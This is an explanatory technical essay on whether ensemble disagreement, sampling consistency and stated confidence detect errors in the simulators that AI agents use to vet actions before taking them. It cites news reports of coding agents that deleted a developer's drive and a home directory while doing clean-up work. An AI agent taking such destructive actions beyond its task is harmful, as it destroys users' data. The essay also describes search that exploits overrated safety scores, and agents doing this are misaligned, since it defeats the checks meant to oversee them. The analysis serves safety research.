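# Whether ensemble disagreement, self-consistency and stated confidence reveal simulator error when actions are chosen by search

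## How an agent checks actions in simulation, and what the three warning signals measure

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or moving a robot arm. Many agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to propose the next action. Some proposed actions are hard or impossible to reverse.

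One safeguard is for the agent to simulate an action first and take it only if the predicted outcome looks safe. A simulator, usually called a world model in research papers, is any model that predicts what would happen if the agent took a particular action. Engineers train some simulators on records of past actions and their results. Others are ordinary language models prompted to predict outcomes.

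A known weakness of this safeguard is that an agent that compares many actions and takes the one with the best predicted safety tends to choose one whose safety the simulator overestimates. Three warning signals might reveal such errors even when the true outcome is unknown: disagreement among several simulators, variation among repeated answers from one model, and the confidence a model states in words. Whether they do depends on what each signal measures and what counts as detecting an error.

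### The pre-action check

In the basic check, the agent proposes K candidate actions and the simulator predicts the outcome of each. A scoring rule scores each predicted outcome for safety, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. *R-WoM* (2025), a method for agents that operate computers, formalizes this check with m candidates, each simulated k steps ahead. The paper's stated reason for simulating first is that many real actions are irreversible or hard to undo. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes related methods, including a system that writes virtual test reports for several candidate software patches and picks the patch with the best report before running real tests.

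Some designs check one candidate action at a time. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail of this type for computer-using agents, predicts an action's short-term and long-term risks before the action runs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a general version as a gate. The simulator predicts the consequences of a candidate, and a rule either admits the candidate or sends it back for the agent to revise and submit again. The tests used four language models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks, and the results were mixed. With Qwen3.5-27B, the gate raised a safety-adherence score on the workflows from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the same model received the predictions only as advice, the score fell by 3.4 points. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the household tasks, the gate lowered the share of runs confirmed as both successful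 and safe from about 28% to 21%.

An agent that keeps revising an action until it passes a gate of this kind is also searching, even though the gate does not pick the best of K. The agent ends up with an action filtered for a high simulated score.

### A full disk and four simulators

The running example is an agent that has to free disk space on a nearly full server. It proposes K = 20 actions, and J = 4 simulators score each one. One candidate action deletes a directory called "index_cache". The name suggests a cache, a temporary copy that software can rebuild, and all four simulators treat the directory as unused. In fact, a search service keeps its live data there, and the last backup has about a 5% chance of restoring everything.

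Comparable accidents have happened. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports one user's account of a coding agent that was supposed to clear a project's cache but erased a whole drive. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an agent had a fresh copy of itself review a clean-up script, and a later test of the script deleted the developer's home directory. Neither account mentions a simulator that scored candidate actions, so they illustrate the mistake and the damage it can do but don't show how well the check works.

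Some notation makes the example exact. Let q(a) be the true safety of action a: the probability that nothing anyone needs disappears for good if the agent takes it. Simulator j, one of the J members of an ensemble, gives the action a score s_j(a) between 0 and 1. Its error is

e_j(a) = s_j(a) − q(a),

which is positive when the simulator is too optimistic. The agent ranks actions by the mean score s̄(a), whose error is ē(a) = s̄(a) − q(a). For the selected action, this error is the overstatement: how much safer the action looked than it was. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use almost the same notation for language models that grade text. They first put the graders on a common scale, and they separate out any constant that a grader adds to all answers to one question.

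The table shows the five candidates with the highest mean scores. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Candidate action | True safety q | Scores of the four simulators | Mean score | Spread (standard deviation) | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "index_cache" | 0.05 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.007 | +0.93 |
| Clear the package manager's downloads | 0.95 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.016 | +0.01 |
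| Compress old logs | 0.91 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.022 | +0.03 |
| Remove old container images | 0.87 | 0.90, 0.96, 0.88, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.032 | +0.05 |
| Delete last month's crash dumps | 0.82 | 0.95, 0.87, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.041 | +0.08 |

The agent deletes the live data, because 0.98 is the highest mean score on the list.

### How each signal works

Disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one action:

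D(a) = (1/J) Σ_j (s_j(a) − s̄(a))².

The spread in the table is the square root of D(a). True safety q(a) is the same for every member, so it cancels out of each difference, and D(a) equals (1/J) Σ_j (e_j(a) − ē(a))². Disagreement therefore measures how much the members' errors differ and leaves out any error they all share. The spread for deleting "index_cache" is 0.007, the smallest of the five. The signal requires J simulations per action and, if the members are trained models, usually J training runs.

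Self-consistency needs only one language model. The agent asks it the same question several times, with random sampling on so that the answers can differ, and counts how often they agree. If nine of ten simulations of an action end in "no data lost" and one ends in "data lost", the agreement rate is 0.9. Entropy is a finer measure, defined as −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of samples that give answer i. It is 0 when all samples agree, 0.47 bits for the nine-to-one split and 1 bit for a five-to-five split. When the model answers in free text, someone first has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same, and that decision affects both measures.

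Stated confidence is the model's answer to an additional question about how likely its prediction is to be right, from 0 to 100%. The model writes this number as text, whereas token probabilities are the weights it computes internally for each possible next word. The form of the question also matters. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, collected a language-model judge's confidence in comparisons of two answers through a five-point scale, token probabilities and a direct request for a probability. The requested probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, and the token probabilities by 0.27. These results are for judges of text, and a simulator of actions might behave differently. Agents already use such a signal. In WAC, a web agent described in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a judge attaches a confidence to each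 simulated candidate, and the agent proposes new candidates if all of them fall below a threshold.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

A prediction has epistemic uncertainty when the simulator lacks information that somebody could obtain, such as what "index_cache" contains. A day of monitoring which programs read it would settle that question. Uncertainty that comes from chance, such as whether a power cut will interrupt the move of a large file, is called aleatoric, and no inspection beforehand removes it.

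Gaps in training data are a common source of epistemic uncertainty. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a simulator that predicts the output of machine-learning programs before they run. Its training data includes failed runs, on the grounds that a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where a search needs it most. Adding the right data reduces this kind of uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin, which no amount of data would reduce.

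For an outcome with two possible values, such as data lost or not lost, a short identity separates the two kinds. If each score s_j is that member's probability of a safe outcome, then

s̄(1 − s̄) = (1/J) Σ_j s_j(1 − s_j) + D.

The left side is the total variance of the ensemble's prediction. The sum on the right is the average variance that the members attribute to chance, and D is the remainder, which measures how much they disagree about the probability. If four members all give 0.5, the total is 0.25 and D is 0, so all of the uncertainty counts as chance. If two members give 0 and the other two give 1, the total is still 0.25, but D is now 0.25, so all of the uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge. These labels can be wrong if the members' predictions are poor. For example, four simulators that all lack the same information about a directory's contents may all give 0.5, and their lack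 of knowledge would then count as chance.

Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. Repeated samples mix this with uncertainty from chance, because samples from a model that correctly simulates a coin toss will also differ. A stated probability of 50% might reflect either kind.

What counts as chance depends on what the simulator can observe. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained language models to predict the next board in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players write their orders in secret. Their larger trained model, Qwen3-8B, predicted the whole board correctly in 65.1% of cases when it received everyone's orders and in 20.8% when it received only one player's. To that player, the others' moves look like chance. But when Ni and colleagues later had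 an agent play the game, its six opponents followed a deterministic program, so a better model of that program would have made their moves predictable.

The identity also limits how much disagreement there can be about the actions a search prefers. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the sum on the right cannot be negative, and D cannot exceed s̄(1 − s̄). At a mean score of 0.5 the spread can reach 0.5, but at 0.98 it cannot exceed 0.14. An action chosen for its high mean score can therefore show little disagreement, whether or not the score is correct. The limit is even stricter for signals from a single model. If the safety score is the share of ten samples that end well, the best score, ten out of ten, also means perfect agreement. If the score is the model's own stated probability that the action is safe, choosing the highest score means choosing the most confident answer.

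### Why selection favours optimistic errors

A simulator's scores can be right on average for every action and still be too high on average for the action the agent selects. Suppose two actions both have a true safety of 0.7, and the simulator independently scores each one as either 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. Each score averages 0.7, but the agent picks the action with the higher score. That score is 0.9 in three cases out of four and 0.5 in the fourth, so it averages 0.8 and overstates the action's safety by 0.1. With five such actions the average overstatement rises to 0.19, and with ten it is almost 0.2, the most it can be.

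The same thing happens if the agent uses a gate, accepting any action that scores above 0.8. In this example, every action it accepts is overrated by 0.2.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of business decisions. In their standard case, estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If three options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty equal options, the average shortfall is about 2. The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often has the highest estimate. Their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original article gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation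 case because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than it reported.

Afrin and Shihab derived an upper bound on how much an ensemble's mean score is expected to overstate the selected candidate. If the errors of the mean score are centred on zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where K is the number of candidates. The bound rises slowly with K, increasing by about 73% when K goes from 10 to 1,000.

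Errors contribute to the curse only when they differ between candidate actions. If a simulator overestimates the safety of all twenty actions by 0.1, the agent makes the same choice it would have made without the error. This uniform error can still do harm when actions must meet a fixed safety threshold, because more of them will pass.

Experiments with learned simulators show the pattern, although most of them measure progress toward a goal rather than safety. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), a planner adjusted its actions step by step to lower a simulator's predicted cost. Over 720 planning situations, the predicted cost kept falling with more steps, while the gap between real and predicted cost nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Ni and colleagues saw something similar in Diplomacy. When a language model scored the agent's candidate orders without knowing the other players' orders, adding candidates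 raised the predicted gain for the chosen one, but the realized gain did not rise with it. Search does more harm when the simulator's errors are larger, and it helped when the model did know the other players' orders. With ten candidates, the best model then came close to what the game's own rules engine achieved.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how much harm simulator error can do. In *Search or Scoring?*, they studied planners that use a learned simulator to control robots and other simulated bodies. They argue that when prediction errors are large, the best-scoring of many candidates is usually the most overrated one. On 168 new robot-arm tasks, they compared two ways of using recorded demonstrations. Executing an average of the nearest demonstrations, without a simulator, solved 127 tasks. When the simulator chose among the demonstrations, the planner solved at most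 87.

### What it means for a signal to track error

Selection changes which errors reach the real world, so the claim that a signal "tracks error" can mean several things. It may mean that the signal is higher where the error is larger across all candidate actions, or only across the high-scoring ones, which are the only actions the search might select. It may also mean that the signal is high whenever the search returns a badly overrated action. Testing this last claim takes many searches, because each search returns only one action.

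Such tests commonly use two statistics, rank correlation and AUROC. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders, with 0 meaning no relation. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn bad case gets a higher signal than a randomly drawn good case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

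The server example shows how much the meanings can differ. Suppose the fifteen candidates outside the earlier table have lower mean scores, larger spreads and larger errors than the crash dumps. Suppose also that, among the nineteen actions other than the deletion of "index_cache", a larger spread always goes with a larger error. An action counts as badly overrated if its error exceeds 0.3, and we assume this is true of the deletion and four low-scoring actions.

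| Question put to the disagreement signal | Actions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rank errors over all candidates? | 20 | Rank correlation 0.71, AUROC 0.80 |
| Does it rank errors among the high scorers? | Top 5 | Rank correlation 0.00, AUROC 0.00 |
| Does it flag the selected action? | 1 | No: the spread is the lowest of all 20 |

The signal would score well in an evaluation over all candidate actions. The agent would still delete the live data without a warning, because that score comes from actions the agent was never going to take.

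Landesberg measured a gap of this kind in a language-model judge's scores rather than in a warning signal. On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality scores across the whole data set, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help in choosing between those answers.

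Overall accuracy can also mislead when dangerous actions are rare. Zhao and colleagues had seven language models predict risks in recorded agent runs. The models missed many risks but still had fairly high accuracy, because most of the recorded actions were harmless and easy to label as such.

The score that a planner optimizes can also be accurate on real outcomes but inaccurate on simulated ones. In the robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues applied the planner's scoring rule to the real scenes that its actions produced, and the rule separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was only 0.54 when they applied the same rule to the simulator's predictions of those scenes, which are all that an agent has before it acts.

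## The case that disagreement marks where a simulator is wrong

In the server example, disagreement gives no warning because all four simulators make the same mistake. The case for using disagreement assumes that the simulators' mistakes differ. Models trained separately on the same records agree wherever the records determine the answer. Elsewhere, nothing in their training makes them agree, so their predictions diverge. On this view, disagreement measures uncertainty caused by a lack of data, and a planner that avoids disagreement stays where the simulator is reliable.

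The evidence below is direct because it comes from learned simulators used for control. Most of it concerns simulated robots and measures progress toward a goal, not safety.

### Why separately trained models diverge

The members of an ensemble differ mainly because engineers start each network from different random weights and often train each one on its own bootstrap resample, a random draw from the records in which some records appear more than once and others not at all.

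A simple case shows why the members then spread out away from the data. Suppose the simulator is a straight line fitted to n noisy records (x_i, y_i), where x̄ is the average input and the noise has standard deviation σ. If an engineer refits the line to many resamples, the variance of the refitted predictions at a new input x is about

σ² [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²].

With 100 records, σ = 1 and inputs whose standard deviation is also 1, the spread is 0.10 at the centre of the data, 0.32 at three standard deviations from the centre and 1.0 at ten. If the true relation is a straight line, the same formula gives the expected squared error of the line fitted to all the records. The spread is then a good estimate of the typical error, and computing it doesn't require observing the true outcome.

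Independent errors also help with the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example, actions with a true safety of 0.7 scored either 0.5 or 0.9 by chance, and search favoured those that scored 0.9. A second simulator with independent errors, not used in the selection, would give the selected actions 0.7 on average. It would give half of them 0.5, and the difference from the first score would expose the error.

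Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, state the argument in terms of information. They write the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the next state s′ as

I(s′; θ) = H(s′) − E_θ[H(s′ | θ)],

where H is entropy and θ stands for the model's parameters. As in the earlier split of the variance, this is the total uncertainty minus the part due to chance. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so Jeong and colleagues use the variance across members instead. For a single predicted quantity with noise variance σ², they show that I is at most ½ log(1 + D/σ²), where D is the disagreement.

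### From training on an ensemble to penalizing disagreement

The first methods used ensembles without penalizing disagreement. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO; Kurutach et al., 2018) trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, on simulated experience. It trains several simulators and draws each simulated step from one of them at random, so the policy can exploit an error peculiar to one simulator only some of the time. It also stops a round of training when the policy is improving in too few of the simulators.

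Chua and colleagues (2018) introduced ensembles into planning with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes PETS as an early method that combined learned dynamics with sampling-based planning and optimized a new action sequence at every step. Each model in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, which keeps the noise a model predicts separate from the differences between models. The planner simulates each candidate sequence many times across the ensemble and ranks the candidates by average total reward. Disagreement therefore lowers a candidate's rank only if the models that differ from the rest predict less reward.

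Both methods let the agent act, observe its mistakes and retrain the simulators. In offline reinforcement learning the agent can't do this, because it has to learn from a fixed set of records before it acts. An agent considering an irreversible action is in a similar position. In 2020 two groups independently proposed penalizing the planner for uncertainty in the offline setting.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the simulated reward. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error there, the policy trains on

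r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where λ sets the price of uncertainty.

The server example shows how such a penalty can work when disagreement serves as u. Suppose one of the four simulators had been trained on records of a search service that kept live data in a similar directory. It scores the deletion of "index_cache" at 0.88, and the other three score it at 1.00. The mean is 0.97, still the highest on the list, but the spread is now 0.052. With λ = 1, the deletion's penalized score is 0.918. Clearing the package manager's downloads has a mean of 0.96 and a spread of 0.016, so its penalized score is 0.944. The agent therefore clears the downloads, and the one simulator's lower score has prevented the loss.

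The second method, MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020), ends the simulation when the members disagree too much. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as adding an early termination condition to a simulator much like MOPO's. In the theory behind MOReL, a simulated run enters a state with negative reward and no exit once the learned dynamics are too far from the true ones. Nobody can measure that distance without the real environment, so the practical algorithm uses the largest difference between any two members' predictions (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

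Yu and colleagues prefer the gradual penalty because it allows a policy to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That suits a walking robot that can recover from a stumble. MOReL's hard limit may be better for an agent that deletes files, since one risky step can lose the data.

### The guarantee and the assumption behind it

MOPO comes with a proof that the penalty protects the policy however hard the search is. The proof starts from an exact expression for the simulator's overall error. Let η(π) be the true return of policy π, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, and let η̂(π) be its simulated return. Then

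η̂(π) − η(π) = γ E_π[G(s, a)].

Here G(s, a) is the difference in expected true value between the next state the simulator predicts and the one the real environment would produce. E_π is the sum of these differences over the steps π takes in the simulator, with the same discounting.

The next step assumes that c·u(s, a) is at least |G(s, a)| for every state and action. Setting λ = γc then makes the penalized return a lower bound on the true return of every policy. For rewards of size at most r_max, Yu and colleagues take c = r_max/(1 − γ) and let u bound a standard distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, which is large compared with a reward of at most 1.

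Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the penalized return. The theorem says that

η(π̂) ≥ max_π { η(π) − 2λε_u(π) },

where ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u along the steps that π takes in the simulator. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small. This includes the policy that produced the records, since the simulator should be accurate on the kind of data it trained on. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may underrate a good policy by up to λε_u(π), and the penalty then takes off the same amount again.

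For a single choice among candidate actions, the argument fits in one line. Suppose the mean score s̄(a) is within u(a) of the true safety q(a) for every candidate, and the agent picks the action â with the highest s̄(a) − u(a). Then, for every other candidate a,

q(â) ≥ s̄(â) − u(â) ≥ s̄(a) − u(a) ≥ q(a) − 2u(a).

This guarantee survives more search because a bound that holds for all actions also holds for the one selected, even if the search specifically favors overrated actions. An error estimate that is right only on average can be too low for the selected action.

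The result depends on u being a true upper bound, and nobody has shown that disagreement is one. In the original server example, the error in the score for deleting "index_cache" is more than a hundred times the spread. No value of λ would change the agent's choice, because the deletion has both the highest mean score and the smallest spread.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their analysis assumes an oracle that supplies the bound, and they write that the estimator they use in practice "lacks theoretical guarantees". That estimator is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state and reward, which is meant to capture noise and doesn't measure disagreement between members. Some later papers, including the one by Jeong and colleagues, describe MOPO as penalizing disagreement, but in MOPO disagreement appears only as an alternative tested in an appendix.

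That test compared several penalties on two tasks close to the recorded behaviour and two that required leaving it. In the first of the harder tasks, a simulated two-legged runner had to jump, although the records only showed it running. In the second, a four-legged body had to run at a 30-degree angle, although it had been recorded only running straight ahead. The table gives the average returns.

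| Penalty on the simulated reward | Runner, jumping | Four-legged body, 30 degrees | Runner, recorded task | Walker, recorded task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 | 6,406 | 1,916 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 | 6,449 | 1,924 |
| True prediction error | 3,819 | not available | 6,984 | not available |
| None | −981 | 19 | 6,409 | 1,421 |

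Each of the two practical penalties made a large difference on the two harder tasks, where the planner had the most opportunity to exploit errors. Neither made any real difference on the runner's recorded task. Without a penalty, the average was −981, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625 over six runs. Even with a penalty, MOPO did worse than the best run in the records when Yu and colleagues had the four-legged body run at 60 or 90 degrees.

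These results support penalizing uncertainty, but they are weak evidence that either signal tracks error. On the jumping task, penalizing the true prediction error worked slightly less well than penalizing MOPO's rough estimate of it. A penalty can apparently raise the return for reasons other than accuracy, for instance by keeping the policy close to the recorded data.

### Comparing the penalties with the true error

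Lu and colleagues trained ensembles on standard datasets for two simulated bodies, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and computed several uncertainty measures from the same ensembles. They compared each measure with the prediction error, calculated as the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state.

Lu and colleagues first tested the measures on records of the same body collected by other policies. Their second test came closer to the situation of a searching agent. They trained policies inside the learned simulator for 500 iterations without any penalty and kept the five whose simulated return most exceeded their real return. They then loaded each state and action from these policies' simulated runs into the real physics engine to see what would have happened next. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error.

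| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other records | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
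| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best overall. Its square is the average noise variance the members predict plus the variance of their mean predictions, so it reflects both predicted noise and disagreement. MOReL's measure, which depends only on disagreement, did almost as well.

MOPO's predicted noise did almost as well. It is meant to capture randomness in the environment, but the physics engine is deterministic, so predicted noise in these tests could only reflect the model's own difficulty in predicting. In an environment with real randomness, the two measures could differ.

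The measures in the bottom two rows also capture disagreement, but they compare the members' whole predicted distributions. Lu and colleagues attribute these measures' poor results partly to the fact that they depend on how well each member estimates its distribution. Whether disagreement tracks error therefore depends on how it is measured.

For HalfCheetah, all three stronger measures tracked error less well on runs of exploiting policies than on other records. Hopper showed no such drop. Lu and colleagues take the HalfCheetah result as a sign that errors that arise during policy training need better penalties.

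Errors in a simulated run often come as spikes, after which the simulation can return to accurate predictions. Lu and colleagues also tested whether the measures could detect the largest errors, defined as the top 10%, 5% or 1%. The ensemble standard deviation did so with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93 respectively.

Alarms for rare events are still often false. For the top 1%, the average precision was 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for random flagging. Averaged over alarm thresholds, about a quarter of the flagged steps were real spikes, so an agent that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

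The same penalties were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting prediction error. Lu and colleagues measured distance from each simulated state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting the most distant 10% of pairs, compared with 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors. Good penalties therefore follow prediction error more closely than distance, and can be low far from the recorded data.

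This finding favours disagreement over simpler safeguards that forbid unfamiliar actions. A simulator may have learned a rule that holds beyond its records, and a planner that checks disagreement can still use that rule. Lu and colleagues also mention a less favourable explanation: a network may map distant inputs to nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones, so the ensemble's members could agree without good reason.

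Lu and colleagues then tuned four settings separately for each of twelve datasets: the choice of penalty, its weight, the length of the simulated runs and the number of models. The best penalty found was the ensemble standard deviation or variance for nine datasets and MOPO's measure for the other three. The average score rose from 34.2 for their reimplementation of MOPO to 65.2. The gain can't be credited to the penalty alone, because the other settings changed too.

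This study is the best support in this group for the view that disagreement marks error, and its second test used policies that had already exploited the simulator. It doesn't settle whether disagreement works as a check before acting, because it measured only the size of the error, counting predictions that were too pessimistic as much as those that were too optimistic. The exploiting policies were also trained without an uncertainty penalty. A planner that maximizes reward minus uncertainty searches for actions that look good and on which the ensemble members agree, and the correlation between disagreement and error may weaken for those actions. Experiments on reward-model ensembles, which score text, test the effect of this kind of search more directly.

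### Scoring plans by the best or the worst member

A planner can also account for disagreement without calculating a variance, by ranking each action by the lowest or highest score any member gives it. If the scores of five members are spread normally around their mean, the lowest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below it. Ranking actions by their lowest score therefore works roughly like a penalty with λ = 1.16, and ranking them by their highest score works roughly like a bonus of the same size.

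In the server example with one dissenting simulator, deleting the "index_cache" directory has a best score of 1.00 and a worst score of 0.88. Clearing the downloads has a best score of 0.98 and a worst score of 0.94. The agent therefore deletes the directory if it chooses by best score, but clears the downloads if it chooses by worst score.

The planner in *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (GTP) samples candidate action sequences from a generative model and uses five learned simulators to predict the return of each. By default, it acts on the sequence with the highest return predicted by any one simulator. The reasoning is that an agent learning by trial benefits from visiting places where its simulators disagree, because the results will correct them. For its training targets, GTP uses the median prediction.

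This default worked badly with Ant-v4, a simulated four-legged body whose runs end early if it becomes unstable. Small prediction errors grew over the planned steps, and the planner kept choosing action sequences that only one member rated highly. GTP performed much better when it used the worst member's score for training targets and the median score for choosing actions. Since both rules changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

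An experiment with a simulated walker separately changed the rule for setting training targets and the rule for scoring actions. The full method reached a return of 5,546. A less conservative rule for training targets reduced the return to 3,567, while more cautious scoring of actions reduced it only to 5,238 and slowed learning. Replacing the ensemble with a single simulator reduced it to 1,998. The last result shows that having several models helps, but part of the benefit may come from combining their predictions, which reduces the errors specific to each model even if disagreement is not used.

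The case for optimism does not apply to a pre-action safety check. GTP can try a sequence that four of five simulators reject because a fall wastes only one training run. An agent that tries a disputed deletion on a live server may not learn that the minority of simulators that approved it was wrong until the data are gone.

### When disagreement persists outside the training data

This kind of penalty works only if the ensemble members keep disagreeing where they have no data. Further training might make them agree there by accident, without making them more accurate. Jeong and colleagues prove that this can't happen under a certain condition.

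PLATO trains a policy for tasks beyond the range of its training tasks, such as walking on a more slippery floor. A network summarizes each task as a short list of numbers, which ten simulators take as an input. PLATO moves these summaries away from the average training task and simulates short runs with the shifted summaries. When training the policy, PLATO weights each simulated step by 1/(1 + λu), where u is the variance across the ten simulators' predictions.

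For the theorem, fix one input and let d_t be the spread of the members' predictions there after t training steps. Let L be the most that a prediction can change per unit of change in a member's parameters. Let M be the total distance that the parameters travel after step t₀, as a root mean square over the members. If d_{t₀} > L·M, then at every later step

d_t ≥ d_{t₀} − L·M > 0.

After step t₀, each member's prediction can move by at most L times the distance its parameters travel, so the spread can shrink by at most L·M. For example, if the spread is 0.5 at some checkpoint and the remaining training can move each prediction by at most 0.3, the spread will never fall below 0.2.

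The condition excludes any input where the members already agree at t₀, or where they disagree only a little while much training remains. For "index_cache", with a spread of 0.007, the condition could hold only if the members had almost finished training, and it would then guarantee only a spread between 0 and 0.007.

The true environment does not appear in the theorem, so the guaranteed spread implies nothing about the size of the error. The training data doesn't appear in the inequality either. Jeong and colleagues argue that the condition tends to fail on training inputs, where training pushes disagreement down, and can hold elsewhere. They assume this margin rather than derive it, but they checked the conclusion in experiments.

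In Hopper tasks with different levels of ground friction, the ensemble was tracked through 11 checkpoints and three training runs. Disagreement on the training tasks fell by a factor of seven to eight. On tasks outside the training range, it never dropped below 11.5 times the final level on the training tasks, and it ended at 27.8 times that level. A small ensemble was enough to see the difference. Across eight families of tasks, using two members instead of ten changed the AUROC for separating training tasks from outside tasks by at most 0.02, although the results depended more on which members were used.

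Disagreement also indicated more than whether a task was unfamiliar. Jeong and colleagues compared disagreement with how far an ordinary agent fell short of an expert on 30 tasks in which a four-legged body had to run in different directions. Its rank correlation with the shortfall was 0.55 over all tasks and 0.77 among the ten outside the training range. The distance of a task's summary from the training average had a correlation of −0.02 with the shortfall. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about distance, but Jeong and colleagues measured the agent's performance, which only partly reflects simulator error.

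Jeong and colleagues also built a case in which the signal failed. They trained on goals far from the starting point and held out closer ones. Disagreement rose as they moved the task summary outward from the training tasks, but stayed flat as they moved it inward, toward the unseen goals. The weight 1/(1 + λu) would therefore have been about the same for simulations of those goals as for simulations of the training tasks.

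## The case that agreement hides the errors all members share

Disagreement does not measure any error that all the simulators share, as the server example showed. Afrin and Shihab worked out the consequences for ensembles of models that grade text. Their algebra does not depend on what the models score, so it also applies to simulators that score actions.

The argument is mostly mathematical, but some experiments on learned simulators for control bear on it directly. Experiments on language models that answer questions or imitate people provide related evidence.

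### Shared and member-specific error

Split each simulator's error on an action into a part c(a) that all members share and a part u_j(a) peculiar to simulator j:

e_j(a) = c(a) + u_j(a).

Consider the actions the agent might propose in one situation. Suppose that c and the u_j average zero over these actions and vary independently of one another, and that every u_j has the same variance. If ū is the average of the u_j, the error of the mean score is ē = c + ū. Averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J but leaves c as it was, so

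Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

In the formula for disagreement, c cancels just as true safety q did earlier:

D = (1/J) Σ_j (u_j − ū)² = (1/J) Σ_j u_j² − ū².

On average (1/J) Σ_j u_j² equals Var(u), and ū² equals Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement is therefore

E[D] = Var(u)(J − 1)/J.

The variance of the shared error, Var(c), contributes to the error of the ensemble mean but not to the disagreement between members. Members can therefore agree closely even when their shared error is large. They can also disagree widely because of large member-specific errors, even though averaging removes most of those.

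A related identity holds exactly for any single action and needs no assumptions about averages. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995):

ē² = (1/J) Σ_j e_j² − D.

The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, D. In the server example, the four simulators' average squared error for clearing the package manager's downloads is 0.00035 and D is 0.00025, so averaging removes 71% of the squared error. For deleting "index_cache", the average squared error is 0.865 and D is 0.00005, so averaging removes less than 0.01%.

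Members share errors because they have much of their training in common. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the members of a standard deep ensemble differ only through randomness in training, so their spread leaves out the uncertainty from having collected one particular set of records. The paper's experiments suggest that training randomness is the larger of the two sources, which supports using ensembles. In some ensembles, the members also share part of the network. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a four-legged robot simulator with five members that share one trunk, the part of the network that processes the robot's recent states, so they can disagree only about information that the trunk passes on.

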